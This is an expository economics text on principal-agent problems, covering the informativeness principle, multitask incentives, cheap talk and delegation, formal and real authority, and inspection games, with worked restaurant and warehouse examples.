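Here *r* is the strength of his dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance that luck adds to the measured result, and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If the product of the three is one, he should get half of each extra dollar. If the variance then triples, he should get only a quarter. When *c*″ is constant, *α* is also the fraction of the first-best surplus that the two of them achieve. At a commission of one quarter, they lose three-quarters of that surplus because the principal cannot see effort.

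### When does watching add anything?

If a result is just one piece of evidence, the principal may want others, such as a supervisor's impression or a customer's comment. Holmström's *informativeness principle*, from *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), states that another signal has value if and only if it gives information about what the agent did that the result does not. Steven Shavell independently proved at about the same time that a signal that adds such information has value.

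By this principle, results can replace watching only if watching would reveal nothing more about the agent's conduct once the result is known. For example, suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely by locking up, but the locks do not affect how much a burglar takes. Then the burglary itself is the only evidence of whether the householder locked up. The insurer should therefore charge the householder a fixed amount after any burglary and cover the rest of the loss, however large, as a policy with a deductible does.

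Watching usually reveals something that results do not, and even a poor signal has some value. Suppose a supervisor glances at the salesman once a day. She gets a good impression 60% of the time if he is working and 40% of the time if he is slacking. If the employer makes the best use of these impressions, the salesman's average pay falls from $185 to about $180. The glance is therefore worth about $5 to the employer, even though it gives the wrong impression 40% of the time and adds another source of luck to the salesman's pay.

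Holmström's proof shows why results cannot replace watching the work. Starting from a contract that ignores the glance, the employer can adjust the pay of salesmen who made a sale, giving slightly more to those who made a good impression and slightly less to those who made a bad one, so that a man who works is as happy as before on average. Good impressions are more common among men who work, so the change makes working more attractive than before relative to slacking. It also adds risk, but the cost of that risk grows with the square of the change, while the gain in incentives grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger if the change is small enough. The employer can then reduce the gap between the pay for a sale and the pay for none, which saves more on risk than the glance added.

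The other half of the proof deals with signals that reveal nothing new, such as a coin toss. Suppose a contract pays a salesman more for heads than for tails. For each sales result, the employer could replace the two amounts with a single sum that the salesman likes as much as the gamble. The salesman would work just as hard, and because he dislikes risk, the single sum would be smaller than the average of the two amounts.

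Information about luck is also useful. In an example from Holmström's 1979 article, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, she should pay him more when it was that one. Colleagues' results can be useful in the same way. If every salesman in the region had a bad month, one salesman's poor results are weaker evidence that he slacked off.

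The principle does not show how much a signal is worth, and Holmström assumed that the signal was free. If the glance took $6 of the supervisor's time, it would not be worth it.

### Where the principle fails

Economists long regarded the informativeness principle as one of the few general results about hidden action, but later work has found exceptions, including one that involves the floor on pay. Suppose the floor manager looks into the waiter's conduct only when the company does not book. He still catches slacking half the time and never accuses the waiter falsely, so the investigation is informative. Holmström had noted that investigating only bad results can save money, but here the waiter already gets nothing after a failure, so a report against him cannot reduce his pay. The bonus stays at $40 and the investigation is worthless. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb proved in *The Informativeness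 Principle Under Limited Liability* that this can happen whenever the floor on pay keeps the principal from acting on bad news. An investigation would be valuable if it could sometimes prove that the waiter had worked hard despite the failure, because the owner could then reward him. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) found that some informative signals also go unused when a manager's best contract takes the form of a debt.

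The principle can also fail when the agent has more than two courses of action. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, describe a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on an unpromising project that interests him. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about shirking. But if the pet project tempts him more than shirking does, the record is worthless, because he would be in the office every day working on it. The firm needs an audit of the project instead. Even a signal that is informative about every temptation can be worthless, if making one less attractive makes another more attractive by exactly the same amount. Chaigneau and colleagues proved that almost any small change in the numbers would remove this coincidence.

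In *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, Xia (2025) asks when one performance measure is at least as cheap to use as another in every possible job. If agents do not mind risk and cannot earn less than zero, this holds when payments based on the first measure can reproduce every pattern of average pay that payments based on the second can produce. For many pairs, neither measure meets this condition, and the better choice depends on the job. Xia also mentions an exception that Frøystein Gjesdal found in 1982. If the agent's conduct changes how much he dislikes risk, even a lottery that reveals nothing can make both sides better off.

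These exceptions limit the value of watching, but they give little reason to think results could replace it. The owner gains nothing by sending the floor manager only after failures, but having the manager watch the waiter every time is still worth up to $12.50 to the owner.

### Work that is only partly counted

So far the agent has had one task and has chosen only how hard to work at it. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Pay then affects how he divides his time among them as well as how much he works.

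Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week to prepare lessons. She can use them to drill skills that appear on a standard test or to develop her pupils' curiosity and writing, which no test measures. Suppose also that each is useless without the other, so the value of her work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while nine hours on drill and one on curiosity and writing give 9 × 1 = 9.

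Suppose she is willing to work the 10 hours for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them. The head can then ask for an even split and get 5 × 5 = 25. Now suppose the school adds a bonus for test results that comes to one cent per hour of drill. Each hour she moves from writing to drill earns her a cent, so she spends all 10 on drill, and the value of her work is 10 × 0 = 0. With a larger bonus she might work 12 hours, but the value would still be 0. If the school instead penalized good test results, she would stop drilling, and the value would again be 0. Fixed pay is therefore the best the school can do.

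Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, proved this for any job that is worthless without its unmeasured part, even if the agent does not mind risk. Their example is home remodelling. Delays are common and can make a household miserable, yet homeowners' contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time. Such a clause would be easy to write, and commercial building contracts often have one. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a bonus for speed would drive out the courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail that a homeowner also wants. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check their quality.

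The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus. Single-task models usually assume instead that an agent makes no effort without extra pay for it. If that were true of the teacher, a fixed salary would also produce nothing. Holmström and Milgrom think it more realistic that people enjoy working up to a point and need a reward only to go beyond it. A one-cent bonus would make her stop teaching writing entirely only if she also had no preference between the two kinds of work. A teacher who liked teaching writing would give up some of it for a bonus, but probably not all of it for a cent.

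Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for less extreme cases. If the school can measure drill perfectly and writing not at all, the bonus for an extra hour of drill should be:

value of an hour of drill − (value of an hour of writing × hours of writing that the hour of drill displaces)

If an hour of drill is worth $10, an hour of writing is worth $8, and each extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of writing, the bonus should be $6. If writing is worth $12 an hour and drill displaces it hour for hour, the formula gives −$2. The school would then rather discourage drill than reward the teacher for it, even though it can measure drill perfectly.

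A principal can therefore encourage a task that she cannot measure by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain rules that can seem petty, such as a ban on personal phone calls at work. An employer has more reason to restrict a clerk on a fixed salary than a salesman on commission, because the salesman already loses money when he chats. The principal can also split the tasks between workers. If one teacher taught only the tested skills and another only writing, the school could give the first a large bonus without drawing time away from writing.

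Ownership can also change the balance. At the time of the article, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30% of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept what remained after their costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profits, although the restaurants were otherwise much alike. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might ruin the restaurant's equipment or reputation to raise this month's sales, while a franchisee will not, because the franchisee owns the restaurant's future value.

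### Measures that agents can inflate

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described many such failures in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that pay schemes that look inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so. The teacher's case partly supports them, since it can be right to leave an important task unrewarded, but it does not justify strongly rewarding the task that competes with it.

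An agent may also be able to raise the measured result by doing something worth nothing to the principal. The economist George Baker analysed such distorted measures in 1992, and Holmström gives a simple version in which the principal values one activity but the measure counts two. Suppose a bank clerk can open real accounts, worth $100 each to the bank, or sham ones, worth nothing. The bank can count accounts but can't tell the two kinds apart. Opening *n* real accounts in a month costs the clerk the equivalent of $5*n*² in effort, and opening *n* sham ones costs him the same in effort and unease combined.

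If the bank could tell real accounts from sham ones, it would want the clerk to open 10 real accounts and no sham ones. They would be worth $1,000 and cost him $500, leaving a surplus of $500. If it cannot and pays $100 for every account, the full value of a real one, he opens 10 of each kind. The accounts are still worth $1,000, but they now cost him $1,000, so there is no surplus. The best bonus is $50 per account. He then opens five of each kind, which are worth $500 and cost him $250, so the surplus is $250, half of what is possible. This loss occurs even though the results do not depend on luck and the clerk does not mind risk.

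Something much like this happened at Wells Fargo, an American bank that had avoided the scandals of the 2008 financial crisis and was known for prudence. It made its profits by selling its regular customers more products, such as credit lines, and gave branch managers strong incentives to do so. Holmström describes how the bank tightened its sales goals and measured the managers' performance every day. Eventually, some managers opened accounts without telling the customers. These accounts had no real activity and brought in only about $2.6 million. By the end of 2016, the bank had faced $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees had been fired or had resigned, and the chief executive had resigned. Holmström thought the damage to the bank's reputation was by far the largest cost.

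The bank's managers learned the number of accounts from the daily figures, but very little about whether customers wanted them. Counting the accounts every hour would not have helped. Under the informativeness principle, the managers needed a signal that differed between real and sham accounts, such as whether any money moved through them.

Public schools in Atlanta had a similar scandal after American law made test results more important to schools. Investigators found that there had been cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. In 2015, a court convicted 11 teachers of racketeering. As at Wells Fargo, many of those involved said they had felt excessive pressure to perform.

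## Why can the supervisor not simply ask?

The waiter knows how he treats the guests, so the owner could ask him instead of watching him or paying him by results. But he can foresee what she will do with his answer, and if the truth would mean less money or more work for him, he has a reason to say something else. Sometimes she can pay him enough to be honest. When she can't, she will get only vague answers, and she may do better to let him decide.

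### The price of an honest answer

Suppose sorting out the wine cellar would be worth $50 to the owner. The waiter has been down there and knows whether the job would cost him $20 or $40 worth of time and trouble. She knows only that the two are equally likely. If she asks him and promises to pay whatever he says, he will say $40 in either case.

If she offers $40, he always accepts and she earns $10. If she offers $20, he accepts only when the job is easy, so she earns $30 half the time, or $15 on average. The lower offer is better for her, but the hard job, which would have created a surplus of $10, does not get done. If she had known his cost, she could have earned $30 from an easy job and $10 from a hard one, or $20 on average. The $5 difference is lost to both of them.

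With the $40 offer, no value is lost, but the waiter gets $20 more than his cost whenever the job is easy. This extra $20 is called an *information rent*, because he earns it only by knowing something that she does not.

A cleverer question would not help her. Suppose she promises him the job for certain if he says it is easy. If he says it is hard, she will give him the job with probability *q* and pay him $40. If he lied about an easy job, he would make a $20 profit with probability *q*. To keep him honest, she has to pay him $20 + $20*q* for an easy job. Compared with the plain $20 offer, this costs her $20*q* when the job is easy and earns her an average of $10*q* when it is hard. Both are equally likely, so she should set *q* to zero, which brings her back to the $20 offer. She would pay enough to get hard jobs done only if the work were worth more than $60 to her.

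### The revelation principle

The owner doesn't need to check separately whether haggling, bidding or a trial period would work better. According to the *revelation principle*, any outcome that people reach under a set of rules, when each does what is best for himself given what the others do, can also be reached under rules that make it best for each person to report honestly and follow instructions. The owner therefore needs to compare only schemes with rules of this second kind, and the best of those is the $20 offer.

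In his Nobel prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains the proof with an imaginary mediator. Suppose the waiter's best strategy when haggling over an easy job is to call it hard twice and then settle for $30. A mediator could instead ask him for his true cost, work out how he would have haggled, and announce the same result. The waiter would have no reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator's calculation already includes the lies that would help him most.

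The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), and several economists, including Holmström and Myerson, independently extended it. Researchers use it as a shortcut by first finding the best scheme in which subordinates report honestly, often a simple calculation, and then looking for a realistic arrangement with the same results.

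The honest scheme that the principle describes still gives the waiter everything he would have gained by lying. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one stable outcome. There may be others, such as the one in which the owner and waiter both told the arbiter that an easy party was hard.

In the cellar, some surplus is lost because the owner wants to keep as much of it as she can. In an example from Myerson, surplus is lost even though the person in charge wants none of it. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both could gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator might ask for both values and set the price halfway between them. But a seller who values the object at $0 would then expect to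 gain $30 by telling the truth and $45 by claiming to value it at $80.

To keep traders honest, the mediator has to let some good trades fail. In the best plan that treats both sides alike, two eager traders always trade at $50. If only one of them is eager, they trade five times out of six, at a price that leaves the eager one a profit of $20. An eager trader who pretends to be reluctant risks losing the trade, and that risk is just enough to deter lying. As a result, one meeting in twelve ends without a trade that would have benefited both.

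The revelation principle makes it hard to explain why firms have managers, as Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. It implies that an owner can always do at least as well by having everybody report to her, deciding everything herself and sending back instructions as she can by letting managers decide. Mookherjee looks for the explanation in the principle's assumptions, which are that communication is free, contracts can be as complicated as necessary, and the owner can commit herself in advance to how she will use the answers. The first assumption fails for the supervisor of the twenty claims handlers, who could absorb only a third of the information she needed. If a supervisor cannot commit herself in advance, asking can fail even when she has unlimited time.

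### Answers that nobody pays for

Suppose the restaurant's kitchen needs a refit. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, and only the head chef knows what it is. The owner wants to spend exactly that amount, but the chef likes good equipment and always wants to spend $10,000 more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between what is spent and what they prefer, so a $20,000 error is four times as bad as a $10,000 one. The owner can't make the chef's salary depend on his answer, and after hearing it she will spend whatever seems best to her. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the chef faces no direct penalty for anything he says and the owner can't check it.

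If the supervisor believed exact figures, a chef who needed $50,000 would ask for $60,000. If she learned to subtract $10,000, he would ask for $70,000. She therefore cannot rely on any exact figure he gives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in such a situation an informed but biased party can, in effect, report at most which of several ranges the truth lies in.

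Suppose the chef can say either "a small refit" or "a big one", and let *x* be the boundary between them. If she hears "small", the owner spends the average of that range, *x*/2. If she hears "big", she spends (*x* + 1)/2, counting in units of $100,000. A chef whose kitchen needs exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise chefs just to one side of the boundary would use the wrong one. He wants to spend *x* + 0.1, so that amount has to lie halfway between her two responses:

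*x* + 0.1 = ½[*x*/2 + (*x* + 1)/2], which means *x* = 0.3

"Small" therefore means anything up to $30,000, and she responds by spending $15,000. "Big" means anything above that, and she responds by spending $65,000. The chef at the boundary wants $40,000, which is $25,000 from either amount.

She cannot get a finer answer. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. That is $40,000 here, so three ranges would have lengths of at least $0, $40,000 and $80,000, which add up to more than the $100,000 available. A third range would be possible only if the chef's bias were below about $8,300. If it were $25,000 or more, even two ranges would be impossible, and she would learn nothing by asking.

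The owner's expected loss is the variance that remains after she has heard the answer:

0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 ≈ 0.031

If she didn't ask, she would spend $50,000 and her loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The chef's one-word answer therefore cuts her loss by more than half, even though he is biased and she knows it.

The vagueness hurts the chef as well. His expected loss is 0.041, because he bears the same uncertainty as she does and on average gets $10,000 less than he wants. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, she would spend exactly the right amount every time and his loss would be only 0.01, but he has no way to bind himself.

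### Making talk more believable

A longer conversation would barely help the owner. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, calculated the smallest loss that any neutral go-between could achieve if the owner remained free to ignore the advice. For a bias of *b*, it is *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.03 for the chef. The go-between achieves this by adding noise to what the chef says. Noise weakens the link between his words and her spending, so he gains less from exaggerating and can be more precise. With a bias as small as his, two well-designed rounds of conversation also achieve 0.03 without a go-between, and further talk cannot reduce the loss below that.

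Proof would help much more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the owner knows that the chef can get an inspector's certificate stating exactly what the kitchen needs. A chef who needs $100,000 will show his certificate. Of the chefs who show nothing, the neediest would then do better to show theirs, and so on, until only those who need nothing have no reason to show one. The owner can therefore learn the full truth by assuming that any chef who shows nothing needs nothing. This fails if some chefs have no certificate, because a chef who has one can then pretend that he doesn't.

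Conscience or legal risk may also discourage lying. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models people who are reluctant to depart from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model or an auditor's internal score. If they are only slightly reluctant, their reports can reveal almost everything, although with no reluctance the reports fall back to vague ranges. Slight reluctance also leads to wildly inflated reports, but people in different situations inflate by different amounts, so a reader who understands the pattern can work out the truth. Exaggerating still troubles the reporter's conscience or exposes them to legal risk, so they may end up worse off than if nobody had listened.

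Comparisons can be credible even when praise is not. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one, no matter which. The same reasoning applies to a waiter with two bottles of wine. If he says that both are excellent, the guest learns nothing. But if he does not care which bottle he sells, he has no reason to lie about which is better. When the value of each bottle, and of drinking water instead, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The guest also gets a better bottle. A slightly larger commission on one bottle could make the waiter's comparison unreliable.

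### Giving up the decision

The owner could also stop asking and let the chef decide. He would then spend $10,000 too much every time, so her loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. That is less than a third of her loss when she asks him and decides for herself.

She can do slightly better by capping his budget at $90,000. The cap makes no difference if the kitchen needs less than $80,000. If it needs more, he spends $90,000, the average need in that range. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other rule does better than this one, even one that uses lotteries. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the loss, converted into dollars.

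| Arrangement | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides without asking | 0.083 | $28,900 |
| She asks once and decides | 0.031 | $17,600 |
| She uses the best possible go-between and decides | 0.030 | $17,300 |
| The chef decides | 0.010 | $10,000 |
| The chef decides, up to $90,000 | 0.0087 | $9,300 |

The economist Wouter Dessein proved a general version of this result in 2002. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises his finding that full delegation beats asking when the principal knows the agent's bias and the bias is not too large compared with her uncertainty. Delegation's advantage is greatest when the two sides almost agree. If the chef wanted only $1,000 more than the right amount, he could credibly distinguish seven ranges, but each would be $4,000 wider than the last, so the top one would cover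 more than $26,000. The owner's typical error would be about $5,700 if she asked and $1,000 if she let him decide.

The owner does better to pick $50,000 herself than to let the chef choose freely once he wants to overspend by more than about $28,900. A cap can still help her beyond that point. With a bias of $30,000, she would lose 0.09 under full delegation and 0.083 by deciding in ignorance, but only 0.054 if she capped him at $70,000. The best cap falls as the bias grows, until at a bias of $50,000 it reaches $50,000 and the chef has no discretion left. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covers more general preferences. It finds that when the principal cannot promise payments that depend on the decision, her contract amounts to a list of permitted decisions, and that a single unbroken range is best if the two sides agree closely enough.

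Delegation works only if the supervisor commits to not overruling the chef. When he orders $60,000 worth of equipment, she can infer that the right amount was $50,000, and she will be tempted to cut the order. If he expects a cut, he will order more, and his orders become cheap talk again.

Asking sometimes works as well as delegating, or better. In the model of *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed principal who can only approve or reject a project gets the same outcome either way, because the agent's recommendation has the same effect as a decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) consider an expert who chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he learns only what would suit him best. If he must persuade someone else, she discounts advice based on such information, so he may instead learn things that are equally useful to both of them, which sometimes makes asking better than delegating.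 A principal can also share control. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) shows that when two activities complement each other, as a menu and the ovens might, letting the agent control one makes what he says more informative.

The conflict may also be limited to some situations. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a case in a laboratory experiment in which managers chose one of three projects and only the workers knew which was best. In three of four possible situations, both sides preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's favourite paid her 10 and the worker 120. In theory, managers who delegate should give workers full freedom if the fourth situation occurs less than 30% of the time, and no choice if it occurs more than about 48% of the time.

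Managers who delegated restricted workers more when a conflict of interest was more likely. But many managers kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. Relying on workers was more reasonable than the simplest theory suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when they clashed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may be enough to explain this pattern, since even a calculating worker has a reason to keep his reports informative if some managers simply believe them.

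### When the supervisor knows too much

The chef already knew what the kitchen needed, but an agent often has to find out first, and his willingness to do so depends on who will decide. Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority centres on this problem. In their model, a principal with the right to decide uses her own judgement if she has found out enough. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The agent therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not.

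Suppose the owner wants to open a second restaurant and asks her manager to look for a site. Her favourite site would be worth $100,000 to her, and his favourite would be worth $80,000 to her on average. If neither of them learns anything about the sites, she will not open the restaurant, because most sites would lose money. The manager values getting his favourite at $20,000, and searching hard enough to find it with probability *e* costs him $10,000*e*². The owner has a probability *E* of learning about the sites herself, which for simplicity costs her nothing.

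If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and his search was wasted. His search therefore pays off only with probability 1 − *E*, and his best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*. The owner's average gain, in thousands of dollars, is 100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)*e*:

| Chance that the owner finds out | Chance that the manager finds out | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $80,000 |
| 25% | 75% | $70,000 |
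| 50% | 50% | $70,000 |
| 75% | 25% | $80,000 |
| 100% | 0% | $100,000 |

Free information leaves the owner worse off than knowing nothing unless she is informed more than three-quarters of the time. If the manager kept searching as hard as before, a 25% chance of finding out would raise her gain to $85,000. But he searches less because she may overrule him, so her gain falls to $70,000.

Aghion and Tirole explain why the floor manager's watching made the waiter work harder, while an owner's watching can discourage a manager who is looking for a site. When a supervisor watches for slacking or theft, both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, so more watching improves behaviour. In the search for a site, neither the owner nor the manager knows the right answer at the start, and the more the owner finds out, the less the manager's own work matters.

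She could promise to leave the choice to him, but if she later found a better site, she would want to break the promise. One remedy is to give him the formal right to choose. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals are more likely to do this for decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, for decisions on which they trust the agent, and for new kinds of work in which they have little experience. Another remedy is a reputation for overruling people only in important matters, which an owner can build if she deals with many managers over the years.

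Being too busy can serve the same purpose. An owner with ten restaurants has less time to investigate each proposal, so she approves more of them unread. Her managers gain real authority, although her formal rights have not changed, and they take more initiative because they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal should therefore take on more subordinates than she could justify if their behaviour stayed the same. Supervising fewer people and promising to spend the spare time on leisure would not have the same effect, because her managers would expect her to use that time to check their proposals. Urgent projects have a similar effect to a heavy workload because they leave little time for checking.

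The owner's right to overrule also affects what her subordinates are willing to tell her. Suppose the manager knows which part of town has the good sites, and telling the owner would make her search easier. In the second row of the table, he has a 75% chance of finding his favourite site. If her favourite is worth less than $15,000 to him, which is 75% of what his own favourite is worth to him, he is better off keeping quiet, because a well-informed owner is more likely to overrule him. If he had the formal right to choose, he would not have this reason to keep quiet, since her knowledge would matter only when his own search had failed. But if telling her took some effort, a manager who was sure to find his own site might not bother, whereas a subordinate who largely shared her aims might still find it worthwhile.

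## How much checking is worth its cost?

The restaurant owner had no way to check what her chef told her about the kitchen. Many supervisors can check, but each check takes time or money, so they have to decide how often to check.

### The inspection game

Suppose a guard must patrol a warehouse every night. If he sleeps instead and nobody notices, he gains the equivalent of $10. If his employer catches him, he loses $40. Driving over to check on him costs her $3. A night without patrols costs her $30 on average, and she saves all of it if she catches him.

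Neither of them can settle into a fixed habit. If she checked every night, he would always work, and she would be wasting her money. If she never checked, he would always sleep, and a check would be well worth $3. The only stable outcome is one in which both are unpredictable, and each acts in a way that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If she checks with probability *y* and he sleeps with probability *x*, this requires:

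10(1 − *y*) − 40*y* = 0, which means *y* = 0.2

30*x* − 3 = 0, which means *x* = 0.1

So she checks on 20% of nights, and he sleeps on 10%. If the guard's loss rises from $40 to $90, she needs to check on only 10% of nights, but he still sleeps on 10%.

His penalty does not appear in the second equation, which describes when a check saves her at least as much as it costs. If he slept less than 10% of the time, checks would cost her more than they saved, so she would stop making them and he would sleep more. If he slept more than that, she would check every night and he would stop. She loses $3 a night on average under either penalty, so the heavier one does not help her. Cheaper checks would help her. If a check cost $1.50, he would sleep on only 5% of nights, although she would still check on 20%.

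It also matters who receives the penalty. If the extra $50 were a fine that the employer kept, catching him would be worth $80 to her, and he would sleep on fewer than 4% of nights. A bonus for good behaviour has the opposite effect. If she had to pay him $5 whenever she found him awake, she would have less reason to check, and he would sleep on about 23% of nights. *Bankers, beware*, by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports experiments with employers and workers in which bonuses did not get people to work harder. Joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses, though the workers earned less than they did without fines.

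People do not follow the theory exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought in 5 points, and the punishment was 6 or 25 points. In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, both fell, and the effect on theft was stronger. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are less strategic than the theory assumes.

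Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, reach a similar result in a model where people copy whoever is doing better. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until, by chance, one kind of behaviour dies out. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are heavy or very light than when they are in between. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

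### Promising to inspect

The employer would do much better if she could bind herself in advance to check slightly more than 20% of the time. The guard would then expect to lose by sleeping, so he would work every night. Her checks would cost about $0.60 a night, compared with the $3 she lost before. Maschler analysed an inspector who can announce such a plan (*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, 1966), and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership (*Inspection games*, 2002). Von Stengel and Zamir proved that, in games generally, a player who can commit to a random plan does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment (*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, 2004).

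The employer's promise to check is hard to keep because it works. Once the guard works every night, every check finds him awake, and the employer could save $3 on any night by staying at home. The guard would not notice at once, since at a checking rate of 20% about one week in five passes without a visit anyway. But if he comes to suspect that she has stopped checking, he will start to sleep. Deterrence depends on the rate he believes in, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a paper on people who game automated decisions, points out. In the model of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits, and even a willing inspector may deter little if the firm thinks an audit is unlikely.

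The employer could make her promise easier to keep by rolling a die each evening to decide whether to visit, while somebody else watches. She could also hire an inspector to make the visits.

Limiting the number of checks causes another problem, because the guard can count them. Suppose the employer has time for one check in two nights, and the guard wants to sleep through one of them. If she checks on the first night, he can safely sleep on the second. If she doesn't, he knows she will check on the second. Her best plan is to check on the first night with a probability slightly above one in six. He then works on the first night in the hope that she will use up her check, and sleeps on the second only if she has. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves this problem for any number of nights and checks. An inspector who can commit to a plan in advance gets full compliance for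 as long as she has checks left. Her best plan doesn't depend on how many violations she has already missed, so she doesn't need to know the number.

### Checking only some reports

A supervisor who can check reports doesn't have to check all of them. Suppose a manager runs a market stall for the restaurant owner. Only the manager sees the takings, which are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a day. The owner can find out the true figure by counting the stock, which costs her $4. The economist Robert Townsend analysed this kind of problem, known as *costly state verification*, in 1979.

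Suppose the owner needs $37.50 a day on average to make the stall worthwhile. She could ask for 75% of the takings, but she would have to count the stock every day, because the manager would understate any figure she did not check. Instead, she could ask for a fixed $50 and count the stock only when he says he cannot pay, in which case she takes all of that day's takings. This also brings in $37.50 a day on average, but she counts the stock on only half the days, so checking costs her an average of $2 a day instead of $4.

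The sum must be fixed because if she charged different amounts for two unchecked reports, he would always make the one with the lower charge. Taking everything on the bad days lets her set the fixed sum as low as possible, which keeps the checks rare. The arrangement is essentially a loan, where the bank looks into what the borrower has left only if he defaults.

The owner may save more by checking only some of the bad reports. Suppose the stall earns either $100 or $20 a day, and the manager hands over $60 on a good day and $20 on a bad one. If he reports a good day as a bad one, he keeps $80 instead of $40, but if she catches him, she takes the whole $100. Checking half of the bad reports is enough, because lying then leaves him with $40 on average, the same as telling the truth. If good and bad days are equally common, she counts the stock one day in four.

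Random checks work because an honest manager keeps $40 on a good day and stands to lose it by lying. Under the loan, a manager who cannot pay hands over everything anyway, so he risks nothing by understating what he has. Both schemes also depend on the owner committing to check, because the manager never lies and every count of the stock only confirms that he had a bad day.

### Rare checks and large penalties

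The more a person stands to lose, the fewer checks it takes to deter him. Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime is the usual source for the argument that authorities should therefore check rarely and punish heavily. A fine costs society little, since the money only changes hands, but an inspector's time is used up. If the warehouse owner can commit herself to a rate of checking, the guard will work under any of these schemes:

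| Guard's loss if she catches him | Share of nights she must check | Average cost of checks per night |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20% | $0.60 |
| $90 | 10% | $0.30 |
| $990 | 1% | $0.03 |

If the supervisor had not committed to a rate of checking, a heavier penalty would only have led her to check less, as in the inspection game. This is why Rauhut and Junker criticise Becker's analysis, which treats the chance of detection as fixed even though inspectors choose it.

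Checks can be wrong, which is one reason not to make them very rare and the loss from failing one very large. Suppose 2% of checks wrongly find an honest guard asleep. When the loss is $40, this happens to him about once in 250 nights. When it is $990, it happens about once in 5,000 nights, but it may ruin him. His average loss is about $0.16 a night in the first case and $0.20 in the second, so a guard who did not mind risk would hardly care which scheme he worked under. Most people do mind risk, and would want higher wages to work under the harsher scheme. An employer who can ignore the harm to honest guards has no reason to stop making checks rarer and losses larger. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations moves towards no audits and infinite penalties.

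Fairness is another reason to limit penalties. Many people would think it wrong to take $990 from one guard for a nap that hundreds of others got away with, and a supervisor who agrees may decide not to report the nap. Very large penalties for small offences also leave little room to punish serious ones more harshly, so a guard who would lose everything for sleeping has little more to lose by stealing.

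The guard's wealth is the most definite limit on the penalty. If he has only $490 to lose, the employer has to check at least 2% of the time, whatever penalty she writes into the contract. For many employees, the worst realistic penalty is dismissal, which does little harm to somebody who can easily find a similar job.

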